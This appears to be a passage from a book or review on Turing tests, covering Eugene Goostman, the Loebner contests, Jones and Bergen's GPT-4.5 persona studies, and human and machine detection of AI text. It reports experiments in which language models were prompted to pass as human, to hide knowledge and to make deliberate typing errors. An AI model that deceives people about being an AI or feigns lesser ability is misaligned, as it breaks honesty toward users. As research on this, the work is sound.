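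The program finished second in the Loebner Prize in 2005 and again in 2008, when it convinced a journalist from *The Times* that it was human. In 2012, Shah and Warwick held a Turing test at Bletchley Park in which almost a third of the judges failed to identify the program as the machine. At their next event, at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, ten of 30 judges (33%) failed to identify it after five-minute conversations. The University of Reading, where Warwick worked, announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

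The announcement relied on treating Turing's 30% forecast as a pass mark, although two-thirds of the judges had identified the program correctly. The result was also little different from the one in 2012, and with so few judges, one or two more mistakes by them would be enough to lift a program above 30%.

Critics also objected to the role. A judge who noticed a strange answer could blame the boy's age or his English, so five minutes of conversation gave less evidence than it would with an adult native speaker. Warwick defended the event as a proper Turing test because, unlike in the early Loebner contests, judges could talk about anything. Turing's rules don't forbid a role either, since the man in his original game pretends to be a woman. The organisers therefore had a good case that the program followed the rules, but it is much harder to argue that fooling a third of the judges in this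 way showed intelligence.

Like Lori's, the role could not excuse every mistake. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version of the program how many legs a camel has, it suggested a number between two and four, perhaps three. A 13-year-old boy would know the answer in any language, although he might give a wrong one as a joke. A test could measure how much the role excuses by using 13-year-old boys writing in a second language as the human witnesses, much as Colby compared PARRY with real paranoid patients. Judges would then compare the program with what such boys actually write, rather than with their own idea of a 13-year-old.

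### Goostman and four other programs against ELIZA

In an online study before the 2012 event, Shah, Warwick and colleagues also compared Eugene Goostman and four other prize-winning or highly placed programs with a web version of ELIZA. The 116 participants, more than half of them undergraduates, chatted with the programs and gave over 650 scores for conversational ability. They did not have to decide whether they were talking to a human. The newer programs scored significantly better than ELIZA.

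Later chatbots differed from ELIZA in more than the length of their scripts. Cleverbot, for example, collected what people typed and used it in later conversations with others. Many users told it that it was a bot and they were human, so it began to tell users that they were bots and it was human. Someone who found a human voice in its replies was partly right, because people had written the sentences, though in other conversations.

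The programs' roles made a difference here too. When Shah asked whether they could think, ELIZA replied, "Why do you ask?" and Eugene Goostman remarked that she seemed to enjoy being a judge, adding a smiley. Neither program answered the question, but Goostman's reply could pass for a teenager's cheek. People rated the newer programs as better at conversation than ELIZA, but because each program had its own role, the scores can't separate the effect of better language processing from that of a more forgiving role.

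### Giveaway questions and misjudged people

San Martino told Seibel that the programs were recognisable mainly because they repeated their answers and didn't answer her questions. After the 1991 contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber said that this broke the rule against trickery, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times. That broke the rule too, so a judge couldn't use either method.

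The judges also knew little about what programs could do. Before the contest, the organisers had applicants chat with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half thought it was a human. San Martino still wasn't sure when she began judging, and decided to treat each witness as "human until proven computer". According to Shieber, people who knew ELIZA's methods could easily spot the programs, but nobody measured this. Knowledge of computers hadn't helped the 67 computer scientists who read PARRY's transcripts, perhaps because a paranoid patient can plausibly avoid a question.

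Some judges made the opposite mistake and took Clay for a computer. Shieber and *Discover* report that three did so, while Seibel counts two. One judge thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. To keep herself interested, Clay had given different judges different answers about her favourite play, which confused people watching in the museum. Shah, Warwick and colleagues describe later tests in which judges took people for machines because those people didn't know something the judge considered general knowledge. In both cases, the judges were comparing the witness with their own idea of what a person should know.

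In the 1991 Loebner contest, the polite judges took programs for humans eight times and humans for machines at most three times. From 1995, judges could ask about anything and use trick questions. All ten mistakes that Copeland reports from the January 2000 round were humans taken for machines. More freedom to probe may have made judges better at catching programs, but it may also have made them more suspicious of everyone. We can't separate these effects from the contest results, because the programs, the judges and the human witnesses had also changed.

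## What judges did when language models took the Turing test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego published a series of controlled Turing tests between 2023 and 2026. They included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in every test so that they could compare how the same kind of judge responded to it and to a new language model. The Loebner contests had never made this comparison systematically.

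### One witness at a time

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a two-party test on a public website. A visitor chatted with one witness for up to five minutes, then judged whether the witness was a human or an AI. The AI witnesses were mostly OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, run with many different prompts, which are written instructions for how the model should behave.

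In the 4,730 games analysed, judges called real people human 66% of the time. They called GPT-4 human 6% of the time with its worst prompt and 49.7% with its best, which described a sassy young person who types fast, spells badly and is hopeless at maths. They called ELIZA human 22% of the time, slightly more than GPT-3.5's best result of 20%.

ELIZA's two-point lead over GPT-3.5 became well known, but it could easily be chance, because ELIZA played 171 games and GPT-3.5, with its best prompt, played only 79. In judges' first games the order was reversed, with 15% for ELIZA and 26% for GPT-3.5, though from even fewer games. It is more surprising that GPT-3.5, which could write fluently on almost any subject, had no clear advantage over a program that mostly rearranged the judge's own words.

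*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a study of 500 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played once. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. GPT-3.5 had scored only 14% in 28 games on the public website with nearly the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the improvement. OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime, and the new judges had no chance to practise, whereas judges on the website had become more accurate as they played more games.

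Judges in the 2024 study called real people human 67% of the time, significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human. So although GPT-4 reached 50%, the judges as a group could still tell it from a person to some extent. This can happen in a two-party test, where a trusting judge can call every witness human.

### Two witnesses side by side

Jones and Bergen reported a three-party test in a March 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They published the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, adding a longer version of the experiment.

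The five-minute games had 284 participants: 126 psychology undergraduates at San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, who were on average 18 years older. Everyone played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with the human and one with a program, and wrote the first message in both. The programs waited before replying, and took longer over longer messages. At the end, the judge picked the human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. Judges did not learn after a round whether they had been right.

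A typical conversation had eight messages, so a judge usually chose on the basis of about four replies from each witness.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA with its therapist script. All the language models received background information, such as recent news and the instructions given to human witnesses. The basic prompt added only that the model was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. A longer prompt also gave it the persona of a fairly introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows the win rates in the 1,023 games, with chance at 50%.

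| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if judges do no better than chance at telling it from a human. GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly met this standard in both groups. LLaMa with the persona also met it, but the evidence from the students is weaker. The students picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so they may have been slightly better than chance at spotting it.

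Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. If they had noticed no difference between it and the real person, they would have chosen it about half the time. They noticed a difference and took it as a sign that the program was the human, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a short chat, so one real person might regularly be chosen over another. In their view, a verdict shows how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI.

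### What ELIZA's score shows

ELIZA was included to check whether the judges were guessing. If they had been, they would have picked it as the human in about half its games, but they did so in only 31 of 133.

ELIZA is easy to catch, however, and the 2024 study acknowledges that critics could always ask for a harder baseline. The three-party study in effect has harder baselines in GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 with its basic prompt, which both wrote fluent, relevant replies. Judges still identified GPT-4o as the machine in 79% of games and GPT-4.5 in 64%. People could therefore often recognise a modern language model, as long as it had no persona.

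The reasons judges gave for picking ELIZA often suggest that they mistook its evasive questions for human bad temper, because they were used to helpful, polite chatbots. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude," and another thought that it was being sarcastic. These judges credited ELIZA with an attitude it didn't have, but not because it seemed to understand them especially well. Some judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but ELIZA's 23% shouldn't be read as the share who fell for the ELIZA effect.

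### The effect of the persona

Adding the persona to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%, with no change to the models themselves. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA among either the students or the Prolific participants. When the two groups are combined, its 12-point lead over ELIZA is a little too large to dismiss as chance, but small for a program that could discuss almost anything.

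GPT-4o, at 21%, did no better than ELIZA. It never received the persona in this study, so that figure doesn't show how well it could have done. Jones and Bergen cite a two-party test in which judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had a persona. Although the tests were of different kinds, the results suggest that GPT-4o could write like a person but didn't by default.

Jones and Bergen don't think the researchers who wrote the persona deserve the credit for the pass. ELIZA also depended on instructions that a person had written, and a language model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no special prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models so that people can't distinguish them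 from humans.

This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed. The failures with the basic prompt also show that models told to seem human couldn't work out for themselves how a person would behave in such a game. The researchers picked the persona and the two models that used it after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results show roughly the best they could get from these systems, not what a model typically does.

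The persona resembles Eugene Goostman's role as a Ukrainian boy. A shy young person who writes in slang can send short, casual replies that give little away. But Goostman's judges had to decide whether a 13-year-old might write like that, while these judges had a real person in the next window for comparison. Jones and Bergen conclude that a model might fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person in at least half of its games.

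That conclusion is too strong if judges decide mainly by style. In that case, a program could win by writing more like the judge's idea of a stranger online than the real one does. The human witnesses had no coaching in this. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experiment could easily test this by giving the persona instructions to half of the human witnesses.

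### What judges asked

The judges in the three-party study seldom asked the sort of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games, for instance about the witness's job or day. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tested the witness's sense of humour. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and tested its awareness of its situation, such as the local weather, in 13%. Questions about knowledge or reasoning came up in only 12%. A game could fall into several categories.

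Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer see knowledge and logic as distinctively human, now that computers are so good at both. Two simpler explanations are that strangers normally begin a conversation with small talk, and that five minutes leaves little time for tests such as a game of chess.

Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to make the witness abandon its instructions. Few judges did either, and the study can't show that these methods caused their success, because the people who used them may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful, although asking about human experiences had been one of the better approaches in the 2023 and 2024 studies. The change may reflect better models, since their training text contains many descriptions of experiences such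 as being in love.

The students asked more questions about logic and maths than the Prolific participants, who were more likely to ask about emotions or try to get the witness to say something taboo. But these differences don't fully explain why the students were more accurate, because they did better than the Prolific participants with every approach except one. The students may have benefited from having more in common with the human witnesses. They could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus, and had a fair idea of how another student would answer. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

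Knowing about AI did not reliably help judges. In 2023, judges who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, but the later studies found no consistent effect of this knowledge or of how often judges used chatbots. Judges estimated their own expertise, and Jones and Bergen have not yet tested a group of specialists.

### Why judges chose as they did

The reasons judges gave were also mostly about the witness's manner. The largest group, 27%, concerned the witness's language, such as a typo or a "humanly" way of writing. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, for example that one witness kept avoiding questions. Many judges could only report a feeling, including one who wrote, "I don't know why, it feels right."

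An informal style can be more persuasive from a program than from a person. In the 2023 study, judges who mistook an AI witness for a human often mentioned its slang or informal tone, but judges who correctly recognised a human rarely gave this as a reason. But in the 2024 study, judges who correctly identified a language model often complained that it was too informal or seemed to be forcing a persona.

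In the three-party study, judges tended to be right when their reasons concerned how directly a witness dealt with questions, or what the witness didn't know. One judge chose a witness because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Three decades earlier, a Loebner judge used similar reasoning when he mistook Cynthia Clay for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. The inference works better now that language models can display more knowledge than almost anyone. A model therefore has to hide some of its knowledge to pass, as Turing expected of a machine that was good at arithmetic. The prompt for the 2024 study told the models not to show too much knowledge, especially of maths and foreign languages.

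### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four replies give a judge little evidence, so Jones and Bergen ran the three-party test again with conversations of exactly 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games and exchanged about 22 messages with each witness, nearly three times as many as before.

GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa with the persona 56%, and ELIZA 17%. Both language models therefore passed again. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was marginally significant, and LLaMa's could have been due to chance.

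The extra time may still have helped judges a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa won 65% of the five-minute games and ELIZA won 27%, so both did about ten points worse in the longer test. Differences this size could be due to chance in samples like these, and the judges were different people. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is weaker evidence of an effect of time, because the model also changed.

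The five-minute games, which judges could end early, give mixed evidence on whether longer conversations help. Judges facing LLaMa were more often right in longer games, but judges facing ELIZA were more often wrong, perhaps because those who recognised ELIZA at once stopped while undecided judges played on. In the 15-minute test, where nobody could stop early, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Nobody knows yet whether judges would do better with an hour, or with several conversations over a week.

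### Reading instead of asking

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study than Jones and Bergen's, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. It included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, across six tasks. Three tasks used language: captioning an image, giving the first word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The others involved estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting what people pay attention to in an image. Jones and Bergen's judges could ask whatever they liked, but in each of these tests the judge saw only one finished response and decided whether it came from a human or an AI.

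Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the preprint of the study, give these results for the language tasks:

| Task | Judges right about human responses | Judges right about AI responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 57% |

A judge who guessed would average 50%. Judges averaged 53% for word associations, which is unsurprising because a single word reveals almost nothing about its author. A whole conversation, usually of 24 messages, raised the average by only about four points, which is more surprising. The topic mattered about as much as the task. Judges averaged 60% for conversations about technology and 53% for those about music.

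Length again had a small effect, with judges becoming only slightly more accurate as they read more of a conversation. Doubling the conversation to 48 messages produced much the same pattern, although the most advanced language models became somewhat less convincing.

Judges called conversations between two people human 64% of the time and conversations between two AIs human 57% of the time. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, scored 67% when talking to another AI, higher than the figure for real people, but only 49% when talking to a human. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges are better at comparing two speakers than at assessing one alone, which would be another reason to use a three-party test.

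Most judges missed differences in the text between human and AI responses. Simple programs that the researchers trained for the task told the two apart much better than people could. A group of 33 AI experts was also more accurate than the other judges. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jones and Bergen, because recruiting specialists is different from asking members of the public how much they know.

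An earlier version of the preprint has the clearest evidence that the format matters. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) describes a live three-party test in which judges used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges were right every time, whether they had asked one question or twenty. But when judges only read conversations, ChatGPT-3.5 was harder to detect than most of the other programs. The researchers point out that the live judges chose their own topics, including personal ones such as age and family, and were actively trying to expose the machine. Judges who only read a chat about films or sport could not ask such questions.

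According to Jones and Bergen, judges in other three-party tests with older language models also identified the machine more than 90% of the time. In their own two-party test, where judges had no human to compare it with, GPT-3.5 with a persona was judged human 50% of the time. Questioning two witnesses at once evidently makes the test much harder for a weak imitation to pass. GPT-4.5 still passed. It was a better model with a carefully chosen persona, and it benefited from being compared with a real person.

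### Rooms of four

In March 2026, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues tried a group version of the test (*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 2026). They put 17 people and 19 programs running on language models into online chat rooms, four to a room, for three minutes at a time. Every participant, human or AI, was both a witness and a judge. At the end, each named the others they thought were human, without knowing how many there were.

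The human participants were 72% accurate, and the AI participants 47%. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. A random guess would meet that standard one time in eight, so 72% would be impressive. But they also report that only half of the participants people named as human were human, and that people missed about a third of the real humans. Those figures fit better if each judgement of a participant was scored separately. If so, about 28% of the participants being judged were human, and a judge who called everybody an AI would also have scored 72%.

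The study is too small to show whether machines are easier to identify in a group. Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, and the language models were much smaller than GPT-4.5. The models were also recognisable because they sent most of the messages in the room and wrote more than three times as many words per message as the people, who wrote about five.

People made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the programs, except for a model called Qwen2.5-14B, which misspelt words nearly as often as people did. Judges also found that model the hardest to identify, with an accuracy of 64%. The study had only four models, so this may be a coincidence, but it fits Jones and Bergen's finding in 2023 that GPT-4 usually did better when its prompt told it to make more mistakes.

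## Telling a good imitation from a poor judge

A program can pass a Turing test because it writes almost exactly like a person, or because its judges overlook differences that a better judge would notice. In a two-party test, it can also pass because the judges call nearly every witness human. The share of judges the program fools doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, researchers also need to know how the same judges responded to real people, and whether another judge could have told the texts apart.

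### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory assumes that every witness strikes the judge as more or less human, and that the judge says "human" whenever this impression is stronger than some threshold. Real people usually make a stronger impression than programs do, but not always, so the judge makes mistakes. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression that people make and the average impression that programs make. Bias, written *c*, describes where the judge has set the threshold. Researchers calculate both from the share of humans that the judge calls human, *H*, and the share of programs that the judge calls human, *F*:

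$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. If *d′* is 0, the judge says "human" equally often for humans and programs. If *c* is 0, the judge favours neither answer, and if *c* is negative, the judge favours "human".

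Suppose one judge calls 70% of humans and 30% of programs human. The two *z* values are 0.52 and −0.52, so *d′* is about 1.05 and *c* is 0. A more generous judge calls 90% of humans and 70% of programs human, which gives a *d′* of about 0.76 and a *c* of about −0.90. Programs fool the generous judge 70% of the time, but this judge can still partly distinguish them from people. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the generous judge would call about 65% of humans and 35% of programs human.

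Sensitivity is negative when a judge takes programs for humans more often than real people, as judges did with GPT-4.5 and its persona.

GPT-4o was a generous judge when Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), had it read transcripts of two-party Turing tests. The transcripts came from 616 games in which students questioned another student, ELIZA, or GPT-4o given one of several prompts. Fifty other students from the same university also read samples of the transcripts. The table gives the results, with *d′* and *c* calculated from the percentages.

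| Judge | Humans called human | Programs called human | *d′* | *c* | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students asking the questions | 71% | 40% | 0.81 | −0.15 | 64% |
| Students reading transcripts | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 | 60% |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 92% | 75% | 0.73 | −1.04 | 49% |

Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was a significantly worse judge than the students, because only 49% of its verdicts were correct. But the witness was a program in 64% of the games, so a judge who leaned towards "human" was bound to score badly, and one who called every witness a program would have scored 64%. GPT-4o was about as sensitive as the students who read the transcripts, and its main weakness was its bias towards "human". The comparison may make GPT-4o look slightly better than it should, because combining the verdicts of many students with different thresholds tends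 to lower their *d′*.

Sensitivity also depends on the program. The student readers called ELIZA human 12% of the time, and their *d′* for it was about 1.8. They called GPT-4o human 84% of the time when it was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, and their *d′* for that version was about −0.4.

The students who asked the questions did only slightly better than those who read the transcripts, and the difference could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), readers were much less accurate than questioners, but the two groups came from different populations. Asking questions doesn't guarantee success either. In the live tests by Zhang and colleagues, judges always told GPT-3.5-Turbo from a person but sometimes failed with LLaMA-3-70B after the researchers had disabled its safeguards.

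### Encoding, readout and meta-readout

A low *d′* may mean that the texts were too similar for anyone to tell apart, or that this judge missed the signs. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. In their terms, *encoding* is the information a text contains about its source, *readout* is a judge's use of that information, and *meta-readout* is how well a judge can report which signs they used.

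The texts were answers that people and language models had given to the same eight questions about the Strange Stories, a set of short stories that psychologists use to test whether someone understands deception, irony and misunderstandings. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the machine by its wrong ones. They matched each model answer with a human answer to the same question, making 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5.

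Each of the 3,824 human judges read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's, and all then explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged pairs, each of which included an answer by the model judging it. The table shows the average *d′*.

| Judge | Task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Pick the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
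| People | Pick the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The model that wrote the answers | Pick the AI | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The model that wrote the answers | Pick the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |

Because these judges had to choose between two answers, *c* measures a preference for the first or second answer, and GPT-4 clearly favoured the first. The *d′* values aren't directly comparable with those for two-party tests, because a judge who sees both answers has more information. The researchers also calculated *d′* for each pair from only eight verdicts, with a correction that kept it below about 2.6. The averages imply that people were right roughly three-quarters of the time with GPT-4's answers and 55% to 65% of the time with GPT-5's. As a judge, GPT-5 was right about nine times in ten.

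To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features of the answers, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and unnecessary repetition. It identified the source in 98% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 93% of those with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were harder to tell from human ones but still contained plenty of information about their source, and the human judges did poorly mainly because they didn't use that information.

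This comparison is a little unfair to the human judges. The classifier learned from labelled examples, and the researchers had marked some features by hand, while each person made one judgement without practice. Training can account for part of a machine's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues gave a classifier only as many examples as human judges had seen, people were better at recognising human colour estimates, but the classifier was still better in two other visual tasks. Also, nobody had asked GPT-4 or GPT-5 to sound human in Zhao's experiment. A prompt asking for shorter answers and a few typing errors would have removed some of the signs the classifier used.

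### What the judges relied on

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a model to the judges' choices, which gave each feature a weight according to how strongly it influenced them. They compared these weights, *r*, with the classifier's weights, *e*, using a measure called alignment:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{e \cdot r}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

Alignment is 1 if a judge gives the features the same relative importance as the classifier and interprets them the same way. It is −1 if the judge interprets every feature the wrong way round.

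GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. The human judges noticed this, and their alignment was 0.78 when they looked for the AI and 0.70 when they looked for the human. As a judge, GPT-4 associated longer answers with whichever source it was looking for, so its alignment was 0.57 when it looked for the AI but −0.76 when it looked for the human. This explains how it could do better than chance at finding the AI and much worse than chance at finding the human.

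GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but they had more punctuation and fewer typing errors. People still gave considerable weight to length, and their alignment fell to 0.62 and 0.35. They may have been applying a rule learnt from older chatbots. GPT-5 scored 0.92 in both tasks.

GPT-5 was much less accurate at explaining its choices. It usually named features that had influenced it, but got the direction of some of their effects wrong. For example, it said that greater detail suggested an AI, but when choosing, it treated detail as a sign of a human. The alignment between its explanations and its choices was only 0.30. People's explanations matched their choices better, with alignment between 0.62 and 0.64 for GPT-4's answers, and this was also true in the second experiment.

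People's explanations weren't reliable either. When they tried to pick out GPT-5's answers, the features they mentioned were no more likely than chance to be the ones that had influenced them. So the reasons judges gave in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests may be a poor guide to what persuaded them.

### Readers who write with language models

Some people read these signs very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. In each batch of 60, half came from American publications such as *The New York Times*, and language models had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers had to decide whether each article was human or machine-written, explain their decision in a paragraph and rate their confidence. They received no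 training or feedback.

Of the first five readers, four rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did little better than guess. The fifth edited generated text every day and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people who regularly used language models for writing, and all four did well on the same articles. Together, the five frequent users caught 93% of the generated articles and mislabelled 4% of the human-written ones (*d′* of about 3.2). The four infrequent users caught 57% and mislabelled 52% (*d′* of about 0.1). They were almost as confident as the frequent users, with an average confidence rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

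The frequent users then read four more batches. These included articles by other models, paraphrased articles, and articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written with instructions meant to make it sound more human. The majority vote of the five readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

The experienced readers recognised words that language models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as predictable structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that models often wrote "notes" or "explains" where journalists wrote "says". The inexperienced readers often looked for the wrong things, treating any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expecting people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than a model.

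This skill didn't always transfer to a new model. One frequent user, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Anthropic's Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but also mistook 30% of the human ones for machine-written. Another trusted signs of informality too much, and caught only five of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of the 30 written to sound human.

Nine readers are too few to show how common this ability is. The first frequent user was noticed because of a high score, but the researchers recruited the other four because they were frequent users, so luck is unlikely to explain all five results. The models date from 2024, and some of the signs may have disappeared since.

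### Experience that made no difference

In other studies, experience with AI hardly mattered. Rathi and colleagues found that their student readers' accuracy was unrelated to how much they knew about language models or had used them. In Zhao's experiments, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were no better than the others at judging GPT-4's answers. They were better with GPT-5's, but only when they had to pick out the AI. They relied on punctuation and typing errors, and not on length, an outdated cue that the others still used.

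Expertise in the subject of a text doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts written in an academic style, which gives a *d′* of about 0.5. In smaller studies in the review, surgeons struggled to recognise generated research abstracts, and university instructors struggled to recognise generated student questions. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites similar results for peer reviewers in human–computer interaction, and describes the mistaken belief that personal pronouns indicate a human author. An expert may notice a factual error, but a correct text can still have a style that only someone familiar with generated writing would recognise.

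Short training courses haven't helped much either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which training raised people's accuracy at detecting GPT-3's writing to only about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers as a group couldn't distinguish human news from the output of six language models, though those who rated themselves as more familiar with fake news tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.35).

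Even if readers can't tell generated text from human text better than chance, the imitation isn't necessarily perfect. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four automatic detectors on many kinds of generated and human texts. The best detector, Pangram, made almost no errors in either direction, and its performance largely held up on passages under 50 words. So the source was usually detectable, at least for ordinary generated prose in 2025.

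The studies most likely disagree about experience because they measured different kinds of it. Someone who edits generated text every day has to notice its recurring patterns to remove them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for recipes does not. Russell's readers also had a whole article to examine, while a judge in a Turing test may see only a few short replies from a program imitating a student. The studies don't show how much each difference matters. Asking Russell's frequent users to judge Turing test conversations would help to find out.

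### Language models judging Turing tests

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turns Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests into a benchmark for machine judges. It contains 557 pairs of conversations. In each pair, one conversation is with a human witness and the other is with a program. The judge reads both and picks the one with the human. The table compares the original human judges with two language models.

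| Judge | All pairs | Program without a persona | Program with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |

Both models did much better than people, but personas made them much less accurate. Older models compared the same pairs but judged them poorly, with GPT-4 right 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 40%.

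The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how likely a language model would be to choose each word. It was right in 89% of the pairs when it was given only the witnesses' messages, and personas made little difference to it. It was weak on ELIZA, whose replies don't have the statistical patterns of a language model, and identified it only 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

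GPTZero's success shows that the personas persuaded Turing test judges to choose programs over real people without making the programs' messages indistinguishable from human ones. The judges failed largely because they missed evidence that was in the messages. Still, they were relying on ordinary conversation, and nobody can work out the probability of each word in their head. A program that GPTZero can detect can therefore still be a very good imitation to the people who talk to it.

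Hager and colleagues also point out that the best language models in their benchmark were newer than the programs they judged. The models may have been trained on those programs' output, so the results don't show that they could recognise programs as recent as themselves.

Watt first proposed using a machine as the judge in 1996, as a way to test whether it had an everyday understanding of minds. The machine would pass if it told humans from machines about as well as people did and made similar mistakes. GPTZero's high score casts doubt on this test, because a detector can succeed by analysing word choice, without any understanding of what people think or feel.

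### Seven chatbots as interrogators

*When machines judge humanness*, another study from 2026, seems to contradict these results. Seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questioned one hidden witness at a time, asking up to ten questions before giving a verdict. The witnesses were people or chatbots instructed to seem human.

The judges recognised a chatbot in only three of 98 tests, the number of chatbot tests given in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026). *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports three out of 238, but that total includes the tests with human witnesses. The numbers fit a design in which each of the seven judges met 20 people once and seven chatbots twice, with a different prompt each time. When a short prompt mainly told the chatbots to hide that they were AI, the judges recognised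 them in three of 49 tests (6.1%). When the prompt gave detailed instructions to keep a consistent personality, write short answers and make occasional small mistakes, the judges recognised none.

The judges caught chatbots in three of 98 tests. A bias toward calling every witness human could explain that low number, but not why the judges gave the chatbots a higher average probability of being human than they gave the people, 88% against 78%. They evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In their explanations, they most often mentioned whether the witness's personality seemed authentic and whether its emotions seemed real.

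Machine judges often have a strong bias toward one answer. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that nine AI models judging spoken dialogues averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. Several of the models called most speakers human, while at least one heavily favoured the answer "machine".

GPT-5 had an easier task in Zhao's experiment. It saw a human answer and an AI answer to the same question side by side, so it couldn't call both human. The seven chatbots saw one witness at a time and had to think of their own questions. Many of these questions were about emotions and memories, which a language model can easily describe.

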